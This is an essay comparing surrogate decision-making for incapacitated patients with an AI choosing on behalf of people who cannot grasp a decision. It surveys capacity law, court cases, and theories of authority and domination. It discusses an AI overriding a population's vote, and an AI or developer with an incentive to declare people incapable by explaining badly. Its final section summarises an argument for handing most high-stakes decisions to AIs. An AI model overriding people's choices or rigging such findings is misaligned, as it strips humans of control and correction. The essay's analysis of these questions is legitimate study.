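# Surrogate decision-making for incapacitated patients as a model for AI acting for people who cannot understand a decision

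## How decisions are made for patients who cannot make them

In surrogate decision-making, one person, the surrogate, makes medical decisions for a patient who lacks capacity. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, which includes understanding its nature and main consequences. A stroke, a head injury, delirium or advanced dementia can take that ability away, for a few hours or permanently. Someone must still decide whether the surgeon may operate, whether the ventilator stays on, or whether the patient can go home. Medicine and law have developed rules about who the surrogate should be and how he or she should choose. Those rules are also a possible model for an AI system acting for people who cannot understand the decision it has to make.

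Loss of capacity is common in hospitals, so making decisions for patients who lack it is routine on ordinary wards. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) estimates that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when a key decision comes up, as do roughly 40 to 45% of psychiatric inpatients. The figure usually given for older patients is higher. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47% of adults over 65 needed a surrogate within 48 hours of entering hospital. These numbers measure slightly different things, since a surrogate can take part in decisions for a patient who still has capacity for some of them.

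### Who the surrogate is

American law recognises three kinds of surrogate. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025), which follows a model act written for all the states, uses the word "surrogate" for all three. An appointed surrogate is someone the patient chose while she still had capacity. A default surrogate is a relative or friend whom the law authorises if she chose nobody. A guardian is someone a court appoints.

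Patients appoint a surrogate by signing a power of attorney for health care. They can also leave instructions about treatment, whether or not they name a surrogate. The Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act*, another version of the same model act, uses the term "advance directive" for either document or both together.

Doctors look first for a surrogate the patient appointed. In its ethics guidance, the American Medical Association tells them to turn to a family member or someone else close to the patient only if there is none. Most states rank relatives in a fixed order, so a hospital can work out whom to call without asking a judge.

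Surrogates are usually close family. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (2023) followed 748 surrogates of intensive-care patients, and 72% of them were the patient's child or spouse. Half had never acted as a surrogate before. A third of the patients died in intensive care, and 92% of those deaths came after a decision to limit life support in some way.

### The order of the standards

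In one scenario, a major stroke has left a patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine. After a few months, her doctor judges that she is unlikely to wake. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reprints this scenario, which researchers have used in asking patients and their relatives whether doctors should try to revive the patient if her heart stopped. The same facts also raise the question of whether to keep the ventilator running, which her daughter, say, must now answer.

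The daughter is supposed to apply three standards in order, moving to the next only when the one before it does not settle the decision.

The daughter begins with any advance directive her mother left. If her mother wrote that she would refuse a ventilator in a lasting coma, the daughter's task is to see that the doctors comply. At this step, she also considers any wishes her mother worked out in conversation with her doctors while planning future care.

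Often the daughter has no usable directive. In the intensive-care study, 40% of the patients had completed one, and Funer and Hempeler point out that directives are often too vague for the choice at hand or deal with some other situation. The daughter then turns to substituted judgment, which means choosing as her mother would have chosen if able. The American Medical Association lists what she can draw on: her mother's views about how life should be lived, understanding of her own life story, and attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. This is difficult, and in studies relatives are wrong about what the patient would choose about a third of the time.

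Some patients leave no usable evidence of what they valued, and some, such as people with a profound disability from birth, never had the capacity to form a view. For these patients the surrogate uses the standard of last resort, best interests, and chooses what is best for the patient, all things considered. The Association lists the pain a treatment would cause, the chance and size of any benefit, the impairments the treatment might leave, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it. If the woman in the coma experiences nothing, pain and quality of life give little guidance about her ventilator, so best interests may also be the least informative standard in her case.

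The ranking is meant to keep decisions as close as possible to a choice the patient made for herself. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for it. The first is that a wish someone formed and wrote down is better evidence of what she wanted than a guess from her character. The second, which follows the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that a directive has authority as an act of self-determination, something the patient did, while even a very accurate prediction of her preference is not such an act.

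Some sources count two steps instead of three. The American Medical Association treats the directive as part of the evidence used in substituted judgment. The Utah statute, as published on the legal website Justia, likewise puts a directive's instructions and the person's other known wishes into a single duty, with best interests as the fallback. If a directive is only evidence, strong contrary evidence could outweigh it. A surrogate might argue, for example, that her mother had changed her mind or had never pictured a coma like this one. She would have much less room to reopen the directive if it counted as a decision her mother had already made.

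### From estates to ventilators

Substituted judgment began as a rule about managing an incapacitated person's money. English law distinguished "idiots", who had lacked understanding from birth, from "lunatics", who had lost it, and put both in the care of the king. Croucher (2009), in *'An Interventionist, Paternalistic Jurisdiction'?*, traces how the Crown at first profited from idiots' estates but had a duty to care for lunatics without taking anything for itself. The work passed to the Lord Chancellor and his court, the Chancery, which had to manage the property of rich people who could no longer manage it themselves. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the court had to decide whether relatives could have an allowance out of a lunatic's surplus income. They had no legal right to one, but Lord Eldon, the Chancellor, held that the court could still provide for them, looking at "what it is likely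 the Lunatic himself would do" if he had capacity.

Eldon took this large step without much inquiry into the man himself. In *Falling Off The Vine*, a history of the doctrine that Croucher quotes, Harmon (1990) complains that Eldon found in the lunatic's mind only "a generic, reasonable lunatic", one inclined to give his money away. Eldon also reasoned that the allowance would benefit the lunatic, who would not want his brothers and sisters to disgrace him by begging. So from its first appearance the standard included some best-interests reasoning, along with a good deal of what any sensible person would want.

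American courts adopted the doctrine for medical cases in the 1960s and 1970s. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *In Re Quinlan* (1976). Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 22, was in a persistent vegetative state, with cycles of sleep and waking but no awareness of her surroundings. She had stopped breathing one night in April 1975, for reasons nobody established, and doctors believed she would die soon without a respirator. Her father, Joseph, asked the courts to make him her guardian, with the power to have the respirator withdrawn. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor and the state opposed him, and the trial judge refused his request.

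The higher court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that a patient's constitutional right of privacy is broad enough to cover refusing such treatment, and that Karen kept that right even though she could no longer exercise it. Friends and family recalled her saying, when discussing other people's terminal illnesses, that she would not want to be kept alive that way. The judges found these remarks too "remote and impersonal" to carry much weight, but they allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" of what she would choose, because otherwise her right would be lost. They added that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves or those closest to them. With little evidence of what Karen herself wanted, the court relied partly on what most people would want, much as Eldon had.

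The court required doctors to conclude that there was no reasonable possibility of Karen's returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and a hospital ethics committee to agree. If they did, and the family concurred, doctors could remove the respirator and nobody would face civil or criminal liability. A judge would not normally need to approve such decisions, because the court thought requiring this would be "impossibly cumbersome". The committee had to check the prognosis, which is a medical question that other doctors can examine for themselves, but the family's view of what Karen would have wanted got no comparable review.

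Fourteen years later the U.S. Supreme Court favored caution in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983. She breathed on her own and took food and water through a tube, and medical experts thought she could live another thirty years. Her parents, who were also her guardians, asked the hospital to stop the feeding. The evidence of her wishes was again a conversation. At 25 she had told a housemate that if sick or injured, she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". A trial judge thought this was enough, but Missouri's supreme court disagreed and required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases.

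By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to require that level of proof. The Court assumed, for the purposes of the case, that a competent person has a right to refuse food and water by tube. But it said a state need not accept the judgment of close relatives without substantial proof that the patient shared their view. Part of its reasoning was that wrongly removing the tube cannot be undone, whereas if the hospital wrongly keeps it in, the patient stays as she is and a medical advance or new evidence may still allow the mistake to be corrected. The state could therefore put the greater risk of error on those who wanted to stop the feeding.

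*Cruzan* did not overrule *Quinlan*. It allows a state to require strong proof of a patient's wishes, but a state may choose to trust families instead. The two courts considered fairly similar evidence, a young woman's remarks to people she knew, but differed on how far to trust the family when that evidence fell short.

### A decision that nobody can follow

Software also has a role in this system, though so far mostly in proposals. Funer and Hempeler review designs for preference predictors, programs that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Most would advise the surrogate, but one proposal would let an algorithm decide when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate. Even then, people can understand the question. The stroke patient's daughter knows what a ventilator does and what happens without it. She can disagree with the program, and an ethics committee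 can look at both answers.

In the following invented case, that shared understanding is missing. An AI must choose between two plans on behalf of a large population. Plan A preserves people's present ways of life. Plan B offers goods for which they have no concepts, so describing these goods to them conveys about as much as describing novels to someone who has never encountered language. The AI can compare the plans, but the people cannot. Even a group of their best experts, given a year and every help, cannot say what people would lose under either plan. They cannot tell what they would give up or what harm they would risk even under plan A, which sounds safe because it keeps what they know.

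This is a decision beyond comprehension, meaning that the affected people cannot grasp its main considerations even after all practicable help. Like the daughter, the AI seems to need a standard for choosing on behalf of people who cannot choose for themselves, and the three standards are the obvious candidates. Whether it may use them depends on two comparisons.

One question is whether the people facing plans A and B resemble the woman in the coma closely enough for anyone to decide in their place. She can do nothing for herself now, but before her stroke she could have thought about ventilators and left instructions. The people facing the plans are awake, run their own lives, and can argue, vote and refuse, but they don't understand this one decision and never have.

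The AI also differs from the surrogate. The daughter has her position because her mother chose her, a statute lists her, or a court named her, and doctors and judges can step in if she abuses it. So far, the AI in the example has only a better understanding of the choice. Does that put it in a surrogate's position, and if not, what would?

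## Whether people who cannot grasp a decision are in an incapacitated patient's position

A surrogate's power normally begins only when someone finds that the patient lacks capacity. The woman in the coma plainly lacks it, so her case shows little about how capacity is assessed. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) starts with a harder case. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes has a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot, and a surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor, who has known her for 15 years, has noticed growing confusion over the past year and thinks she may now be depressed. Her refusal stands if she has capacity, but otherwise someone else will decide whether to amputate.

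### The four abilities

The usual test of capacity comes from Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), which sets out four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Legal standards vary by jurisdiction, but most include some version of all four.

To express a choice, the patient has to indicate which option she wants, in words or otherwise. Some stroke patients think clearly but fail at this step because they cannot speak or even blink to signal an answer. A patient whose illness makes her change her mind every few minutes may also fail.

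The doctor explains the patient's condition, the proposed treatment and the alternatives, including no treatment, with the risks and benefits of each. To check that the patient understands, the doctor then asks her to repeat this in her own words.

Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat that they think she may die without the operation, yet she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands what the surgeons told her but doesn't believe it.

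The patient shows she can reason by comparing the options and giving reasons for her choice. The doctor judges how she reached the decision, not whether it is a good one. Many people would not share her wish to die with her body intact, but it connects her refusal to something she cares about.

Appelbaum concludes that the woman with the ulcer has capacity if she shows all four abilities, and especially if she accepts that she will probably die without the amputation. Neither depression nor early dementia would by itself mean that she lacks capacity. But because her life is at stake, he would want her to perform relatively well on each ability before relying on her answer.

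This "sliding scale", on which graver decisions require more ability, is controversial. Critics object that a person's abilities don't change with the stakes. A cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is just as good at it when her place at chef school depends on the result. Defenders can accept this and reply that the stakes affect how much ability others should demand before letting someone bear the consequences of a mistake. The sliding scale is awkward to apply to an AI choosing how a whole population will live, because the stakes are so high that people would have to show very great ability to keep the decision for themselves.

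### Rules that protect the patient's own choice

But doctors and judges must presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model act that Utah and Delaware have adopted, contains the American version of this rule. A court can set the presumption aside only on clear and convincing evidence, the standard Missouri required in *Cruzan*. A doctor or psychologist who has examined the patient can also set it aside without going to court. English judges use a lower standard, the balance of probabilities.

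A finding of incapacity covers one decision at one time. In an example from the uniform act's drafters, a patient can set the goals of her treatment but cannot choose among therapies for reaching them. Another patient might be unable to weigh any treatment but still know that she wants her adult child to decide for her, in which case she can appoint that child. If a patient lacks capacity because an infection has made her delirious, doctors must again presume that she has capacity once the infection and delirium clear.

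English judges require the patient to grasp only the "salient details" of the decision, and the uniform act likewise covers its "primary risks and benefits". Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it is enough that she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and she doesn't have to remember it for long. The woman with the ulcer has to know that she will probably die if she keeps her leg, but she doesn't have to know how gangrene spreads.

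These rules rest on a constraint that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inclusivity, which requires any acceptable account of capacity to count most ordinary adults as having it most of the time. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested that appreciation should include a sense of what it would be like to live with each outcome. Psychologists have since found that most people predict their own future feelings badly, so a strict version of this requirement would disqualify much of the population and so violate inclusivity. For the same reason, Appelbaum would deny capacity only to patients at "the very bottom of the performance curve".

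### The English and American tests give different answers

Under the English Act, a person is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Parliament deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but judges rely on the idea anyway. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons given in court judgments, and appreciation was the largest category.

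Inability counts as incapacity only when it happens because the person's mind or brain is impaired or not working normally. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this the "diagnostic test". A man who cannot follow a pension contract because he never learned how compound interest works still has capacity under the Act, because nothing is wrong with his brain. Whoever wants him to sign should explain the contract better.

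The uniform act does not require incapacity to have a particular cause. A person has capacity if she is willing and able to communicate a decision, with help if necessary, and "understands the nature and consequences of the decision". Cause comes up only afterwards, when the professional who finds incapacity must record an opinion about its cause, extent and likely duration. The drafters comment that a diagnosis is not itself a finding of incapacity.

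Plan A preserves people's present ways of life, while plan B offers them goods they have no concepts for. The people choosing between these plans can communicate a decision, but they cannot understand its consequences, even with all practicable help. The American definition, read literally, therefore puts them in the stroke patient's position for this one decision.

The salient-details rule does not put these people in the position of a patient who has capacity. The AI could summarise plan B as a large chance of great benefits with a small chance of serious harm, and patients agree to anaesthesia on little more than that. But a patient can ask what the serious harm is, learn that it is something like death or brain damage, and weigh that against the operation. In the AI's summary, "great benefits" stands for goods that people cannot picture at all, so if they accept the summary, they accept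 the AI's valuation of those goods and have nothing of their own to weigh.

Under the rule, people do have capacity in many other cases. An AI might design a drug by steps that no chemist can follow, but patients could still understand its effects and side effects in a human trial, so they would have capacity to take or refuse it. Decisions that people cannot understand are therefore much rarer than decisions whose workings nobody understands, and an AI's developer could not prove that a decision is beyond people's understanding by showing that its workings are.

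Under the English test, the population has the capacity to decide even on plan B, because no one's mind or brain is impaired. The plan is too hard for human beings to understand, and the law would treat these people as capable adults who lack information.

Little should rest on the American wording, because its drafters clearly had patients in mind. They require clinicians to examine the person in her current state, and their comments refer to "cognitive and functional limitations" and to conditions that may pass. A judge could well refuse to apply the definition to healthy people facing a decision they cannot grasp. The two tests also guard against different mistakes. The functional test stops doctors from treating a psychiatric diagnosis as proof that someone can decide nothing, as they often did in the past. The English requirement protects people who are merely uninformed or unconventional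 from losing their decisions to someone who knows more, which is the danger the population faces.

### A client with an expert

Capable people who don't understand a subject usually consult someone who does, as most patients do with their doctors. Appelbaum describes informed consent as a process in which the doctor discloses the relevant information and a patient with capacity makes a voluntary choice. The doctor has a duty to explain because they know more, but this doesn't entitle them to decide for the patient.

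The AI can be described as a surrogate for people who lack capacity or as an expert serving clients who have it. The two descriptions differ most when people refuse what the AI recommends. Suppose the population votes against plan B, and the AI is confident that everyone would be far better off with it. If the AI is a surrogate, the vote is evidence of what people want and deserves weight, as the present wishes of a patient with dementia do, but the AI makes the final decision. A human surrogate in that position can sometimes have treatment forced on a patient who resists. If the AI is an expert, it must accept the vote. Under the English Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, and a patient with capacity may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends.

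The descriptions also diverge when explanation fails. A doctor whose patient has capacity but hasn't yet understood the operation must try again, and generally cannot operate in the meantime. The failure doesn't give the doctor a surrogate's authority to decide. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who cannot decide, on the presumption that a reasonable person would have consented. An AI facing a deadline would have little basis for the same presumption, since no one has any experience of how reasonable people respond to goods like those in plan B.

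The comparison with a client also has weaknesses. Someone who hires a surgeon can get a second opinion or talk to former patients, and afterward she can judge the result by whether she can walk and whether she is in pain. The people facing plan B cannot usefully do any of this, so if they said yes they would in effect be agreeing to let the AI choose.

Their right to refuse also protects them less than a patient's does. Under the English Act, the information relevant to a decision includes the foreseeable consequences of failing to make it. The woman who keeps her leg knows roughly what will happen to her. People who reject plan B get plan A or some other future, and they cannot tell what harm that involves either. Someone might even use the sliding scale to argue that these people have the capacity to agree to plan B but not to refuse it. Some theorists accept that kind of asymmetry in medicine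 when refusing a safe treatment means death. But it depends on someone knowing that refusal is more dangerous, and here only the AI would know.

A further problem is that neither description addresses how to make one decision for people who disagree. The woman's refusal concerns her own leg, but a decision between plans A and B binds everybody, including those who would have chosen the other plan. A surrogate normally acts for one person, and so does a doctor obtaining consent. Some political procedure would have to combine people's answers, whichever description is right.

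Even so, the expert is the better model, because the population has lost much less than the stroke patient has. People can still set goals, say what they refuse to risk, and decide whom to trust with the parts they cannot follow. Under the uniform act, a patient would keep each of those powers that she can still exercise, and a surrogate would make only the decisions she cannot. The surrogate model therefore fits, at most, the decisions that people cannot make themselves.

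### When everyone is in the same position

An incapacitated patient cannot understand her situation, but other people can. When an AI acts for people who cannot understand a decision, no other person can understand it either. How much this difference matters is an open question.

The number of people who cannot understand a decision doesn't matter in the most obvious way. If understanding is what counts, each person's capacity depends on their own understanding, however many others are in the same state. If contaminated water left every adult in a village delirious, no one there would gain capacity because the neighbours were equally confused, and a doctor from outside would be right to treat them.

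The inclusivity constraint, which requires that most adults have capacity most of the time, doesn't rule out finding that everyone lacks capacity either, at least for a single decision. People could lack the capacity to decide on plan B and still run the rest of their lives. But if AI systems took over energy policy, medicine and law on the ground that no human could follow the important questions, ordinary adults would lack capacity for much of what governs their lives. By the usual reasoning in this field, that result would count against the theory that produced it.

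The delirious villagers do have a normal state that they have departed from. A mind is impaired only by comparison with how human minds ordinarily work. If a limit that all humans share counted as an impairment, the English requirement would exclude nobody, because every failure to understand would come from some limit of the brain.

A defender of the surrogate model can give a good reply by pointing to children. Adults decide for a four-year-old even though nothing is wrong with her brain. Both statutes mostly leave children to other law. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* extends the comparison to beings more capable than humans. Adults generally think they are entitled to set up democratic institutions that children may not take part in and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings far better than humans at social and political coordination,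 if they existed, might claim the same right to introduce arrangements that exclude ordinary humans.

The example of children shows that people without any impairment can need someone to decide for them, but it is a weaker defence of the AI. Other adults understand the choices parents face and can intervene, and most children grow up and can judge what their parents did. The people facing plans A and B have no such third party and may never understand enough to judge what the AI did.

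A doctor tests a patient's understanding by listening to her paraphrase, and must know the facts to tell whether she has them right. No human examiner could do this for plan B, because the examiner would not understand it either. If volunteers gave a muddled account of it, the examiner could not tell whether the plan was beyond human understanding or the AI had explained it badly.

### Who may make the finding

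The AI could claim to know the difference, but its report that people cannot understand the decision would also transfer the decision to the AI.

To address this conflict, the uniform act allows only a physician, a psychologist or another qualified professional who has examined the patient to find that she lacks capacity. Her surrogate may not make that finding, and neither may the surrogate's relatives, the patient's own family, or a partner she lives with. In the stroke case, the daughter who would decide about the ventilator cannot also certify that her mother is unable to make the decision. The bar applies to every surrogate, so no one has to prove bad faith.

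The patient can also object, in words or by any act that makes the objection clear. Doctors must then treat her as having capacity unless a second, independent professional confirms the finding of incapacity, a court agrees, or her condition is too urgent to wait. A second professional's opinion is not enough if the finding would be used to withhold life-sustaining treatment she is asking for. States may weaken these protections when they adopt the act. The Hawaii State Legislature's bill *Relating to Health Care* (2026) keeps the bar on surrogates and relatives, but its section on notifying the patient omits the right to object. A patient who disagreed could still petition a court.

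English law relies less on separating the roles. A carer may both assess a person and act for her, and is protected from liability if the carer took reasonable steps to establish that she lacked capacity and reasonably believed that she did. Someone holding a power of attorney over her personal welfare may also act on a reasonable belief that she lacks capacity. This is practical for everyday care, such as helping a confused man to dress, where calling in a psychologist first would be excessive. It works because other people can later judge whether the belief was reasonable. If an AI reported that it reasonably believed no human could understand plan B, people would have no way to assess that belief.

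Separation is therefore more important for the AI than for the daughter. Studies of trained physicians, who understood the decisions themselves, suggest that good faith would not make up for a lack of separation. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged whether the patients had capacity. Their agreement was no better than chance, with a score of 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In related work, giving physicians specific legal standards raised the score to 0.46, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

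Doctors also tend to err by overlooking incapacity. In a study of 302 medical inpatients, researchers estimated that as many as 48% lacked capacity, and the clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of those patients. Busy doctors have little to gain from discovering that a cooperative patient cannot consent. But if an AI or its developer had the goal of carrying out plan B, the AI would have an incentive to find that people could not understand the decision. It could also produce evidence for that finding by explaining the decision badly. This is one reason the duty to help people understand has to come before any such finding.

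A second AI system could make the finding instead, and might be the only examiner able to understand the plans. The uniform act's list of people who may not certify incapacity suggests a minimum condition for choosing that system. If the surrogate's children are too close to the surrogate to do this, a copy of the deciding AI is also too close, and another model from the same developer probably is too.

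Even a sound finding that a person lacks capacity would not make the AI that person's surrogate. The doctor who certifies that the stroke patient lacks capacity does not gain the authority to decide about her ventilator. That authority goes to her daughter, for reasons unrelated to how well the daughter understands ventilators.

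## Where a surrogate's authority comes from, and whether an AI could have it

In *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, Brock (1996) separates the question of who should decide for the patient from the question of what principles should guide that person. The three standards answer only the second question. Suppose a nurse had cared for the stroke patient for years and knew exactly what she would have wanted. The doctors would welcome his account of her wishes, but they couldn't accept his decision in place of her daughter's. Similarly, an AI that predicted people's choices perfectly would have no authority to decide for them until something gave it that authority.

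### Appointment by the person

Brock compares a power of attorney for health care to a will. The patient has authority over her own treatment, and by signing the document she transfers it to someone else. Her signature is evidence of whom she trusts, but it also gives that person a right to the role, which others must respect even in some cases where she chose poorly. Brock retells the case of a husband who appointed his cousin, a lawyer, because he thought her legal training made her the best qualified. This deeply hurt his wife, who had lived with him for 35 years. The cousin's training may explain his choice, but her authority came from the appointment.

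On this reasoning, a patient who wanted an AI to decide for her would have a fair moral claim to one, even if her family thought it a mistake. She wouldn't have to know how it worked. Under the version of the uniform act that the Utah Legislature passed, someone can appoint a surrogate if she recognises who the surrogate is and understands the general nature of their relationship. It is less clear what she would have to recognise in an AI than in a daughter, since the developer can replace the model behind a familiar name and voice.

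At present, though, the law prevents her from doing this. Utah requires both appointed and default surrogates to be individuals, which it defines as adults or emancipated minors. The Delaware General Assembly and the *Oklahoma Health Care Agent Act* (2023) also define an appointed surrogate as an "individual". The Hawaii State Legislature's bill, however, defines a guardian as a "person", which also covers companies, nonprofits and government agencies, so a court might be able to appoint an organisation that used AI to reach its decisions. The organisation would then hold the role and be accountable for it.

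None of these four texts lets software itself be a surrogate. All four are American, and other jurisdictions may define the role differently. A legislature could also change the definition, so the wording doesn't settle whether an AI should be eligible.

A more basic limit on appointment is that a person can grant power of attorney only over matters she has authority over herself. She may be entitled to let an AI decide about her own leg or savings, but she cannot appoint it to choose between plans A and B, because that choice would also bind her neighbours.

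### Kinship and the courts

When the patient appointed nobody, Brock would turn to the family, mainly because somebody must decide and a close relative, who knows and cares about the patient, will usually do it best. A relative is also often the person the patient would have picked, which Brock treats as a weaker form of appointment.

Brock knew that relatives' knowledge of a patient's wishes was unreliable. In the studies he cites, relatives who had never discussed those wishes with the patient predicted them little better than chance. He replied that nobody else, including the patient's doctor or a lawyer appointed as guardian, had done better. If an AI predicted patients' choices more accurately than relatives do, that defence would fail and the argument from knowledge would favour the AI.

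Concern is harder to compare. Brock values it because someone who cares about the patient will try to find the best course for her, and developers might train an AI to do that reliably, whether or not it feels anything. But people judge a daughter's concern from decades of behaviour in situations that nobody designed as a test, and they have no comparable record for an AI. A few people who have confided in an assistant for years might have chosen it as their surrogate, but most patients leave no sign of such a wish.

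These reasons create only a presumption in favour of relatives. Brock mentions gay patients with AIDS who were closer to their partners than to estranged families, and he would prefer the partner as surrogate. This part of the argument doesn't depend on blood ties, so on these grounds an AI could in principle have a stronger claim than a relative. The presumption also fails when a relative makes a decision that seriously conflicts with the patient's wishes or interests. Doctors or other relatives should then try to have that relative removed as surrogate, which they can do because they understand the decision.

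Some of Brock's reasons concern the family instead of the patient. After the patient, relatives are usually the people most affected. Whether a mother with dementia stays in her daughter's house may change the daughter's whole life, and this gives the daughter a claim to take part in the decision. Brock thinks that if she was chosen for this reason, she may also give some weight to her own interests. Fairness supports this when the burden of care is extreme. An AI carries no such burden. Its developer might gain or lose a great deal from plan B, but that is not a good reason to let the AI decide on it. Since the plans affect everyone, this argument favours leaving the choice with the people themselves.

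Brock also thinks families have some authority simply because they share a life. Their members get used to deciding together and giving way to one another. Talking with an AI every day resembles this only slightly, since the person and the AI have no household or children to make decisions about.

A guardian's authority comes from a court and ultimately from the democratic process that set up the procedure. Statutes that name default surrogates have the same backing. An AI could get authority from this source most easily, because democratic approval gives no reason to prefer any kind of surrogate, and a legislature would only have to pass a law. Brock thinks such approval matters most where there are few other moral reasons for an arrangement. It is secondary for families, but it would have to be the main source of an AI's authority.

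Political authority is also the only one of these grounds that could cover a decision binding a whole population, so an AI choosing between plans A and B would need it. People have long asked whether superior knowledge can provide such authority.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Plato wanted government by wise, public-spirited experts he called Guardians, who are unrelated to the guardians that courts appoint. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) calls this idea the main rival to democracy and presents the case for it fairly. The Guardians can agree that everyone's good counts equally and claim only to know better how to achieve it. People already trust pilots and surgeons with their lives, parents decide for their children, and most adults regret some of their own decisions. On this argument, people should leave government to experts as well.

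Dahl answers that relying on experts is different from giving them the final say. A patient may follow her doctor's recommendation without giving the doctor the power to decide whether she has the treatment. Governments also enforce their decisions with prison and sometimes death. Governing takes more than technical knowledge, because policies trade one good against another, such as a wilderness against miners' jobs, and science cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other. Even rulers who knew the answers would have to resist the temptations of power, and Dahl thinks history shows that they eventually abuse it. There are also the practical problems of who picks the first Guardians and their successors, and how to remove a bad one. Dahl accepts that some adults need others to look after their interests, but he requires an independent finding of this first, through some judicial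 process, because the potential for abuse is so obvious.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether this critique depends on the limits of human beings. Partly it does. Dahl compares people with other people when he concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than the rest that they should have complete and final authority. That comparison would not hold for an AI that understood plan B when no human could. The AI might also lack the ambition and avarice that Benjamin Franklin, whom Dahl quotes, saw in people, though its developer might have them. But even an AI that foresaw every effect of both plans would have to decide how much of people's present way of life to give up for the new goods. Somebody would also still have to choose the AI and be able to dismiss it.

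In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from someone's expertise to her authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians breaks the inference into three claims: there are truths about what governments should do, some citizens know more of these truths than others, and this justifies giving those citizens power over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

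Some further principle would have to connect expertise with authority. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise must be acceptable from a wide range of reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. He rejects the simpler principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws, because it would let Catholics rule everybody else if they were right about what the laws should be. An AI would have difficulty meeting Estlund's requirement. People who cannot check what it tells them can reasonably doubt it, and on his view their doubt would block its authority even if everything it told them were true.

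Estlund does think there can be legitimate bosses (*On Bosses*, Cato Unbound, 2006). His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because a trial is a reasonably good way of finding out who is guilty. An AI could perhaps acquire some authority in the same way, as part of a procedure that reasonable people accept.

Estlund (2019) has since pointed to a difficulty for views like his own in a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism*. The paper starts from the right against paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for her own good. This right has a limit. Interference is sometimes justified, as it is with children, if a person is bad enough at a decision and someone else would avoid serious mistakes. Estlund asks why the right not to be ruled by the wise shouldn't have a similar limit. The person must probably fall below some threshold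 of competence, not just be worse at deciding than the other party. The people facing plans A and B are competent adults, but they may have no competence at all at this one decision.

Estlund leaves democrats a possible reply to the case for rule by the wise. When a democracy bans a drug for people's own good, each citizen has as much power over the others as they have over her. Rule by the wise ends that equality, so a gap in competence that justifies the ban might not justify giving the wise power to rule. Estlund says democrats need a reply, but he does not say whether this one succeeds.

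Philip Pettit's objection concerns domination, not competence. In remarks published by Persuasion, he recalls a Roman image of a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered the slave unfree because he could act only with his master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) uses the slave to show that freedom requires secure independence from other people's wishes. On his definition, one person dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first has a power to interfere in it that the second does not control. A benevolent AI able to overrule everyone would be a master by this definition, however rarely it used that power.

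The definition fits the daughter less well. Her mother controls nothing, but she can no longer make a choice for anyone to interfere with, and doctors and courts can restrain the daughter on her behalf. The population can still choose and refuse, so the objection applies much more strongly in their case. Even there, it may not be decisive. Niko Kolodny has challenged the weight that Pettit's school gives to this kind of freedom, and Estlund thinks that every citizen of a democracy lives under the power of all the others, which she doesn't control, and that this can be justified. Pettit's example of the slave shows that an AI's power would still harm freedom if the AI were kind, but it leaves open whether anything could justify that power.

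### The case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal essay written while visiting the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay's reasons are that AIs could become more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and could decide quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change. It adds that these AIs should be reflective, revising their moral views in response to arguments, because present human values may contain terrible mistakes.

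Bentham's Bulldog argues that before the handover there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they should have shown philosophical skill, stable preferences and good judgement in lower-stakes work such as running a company. An early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

One objection is that this would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds are likely to be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided about the rest of the universe. The vote may also matter only as a means to good decisions. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say before researchers choose which treatments to develop. Even if having a say matters in itself, Bentham's Bulldog estimates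 that billions of beings could benefit for each human who lost their say.

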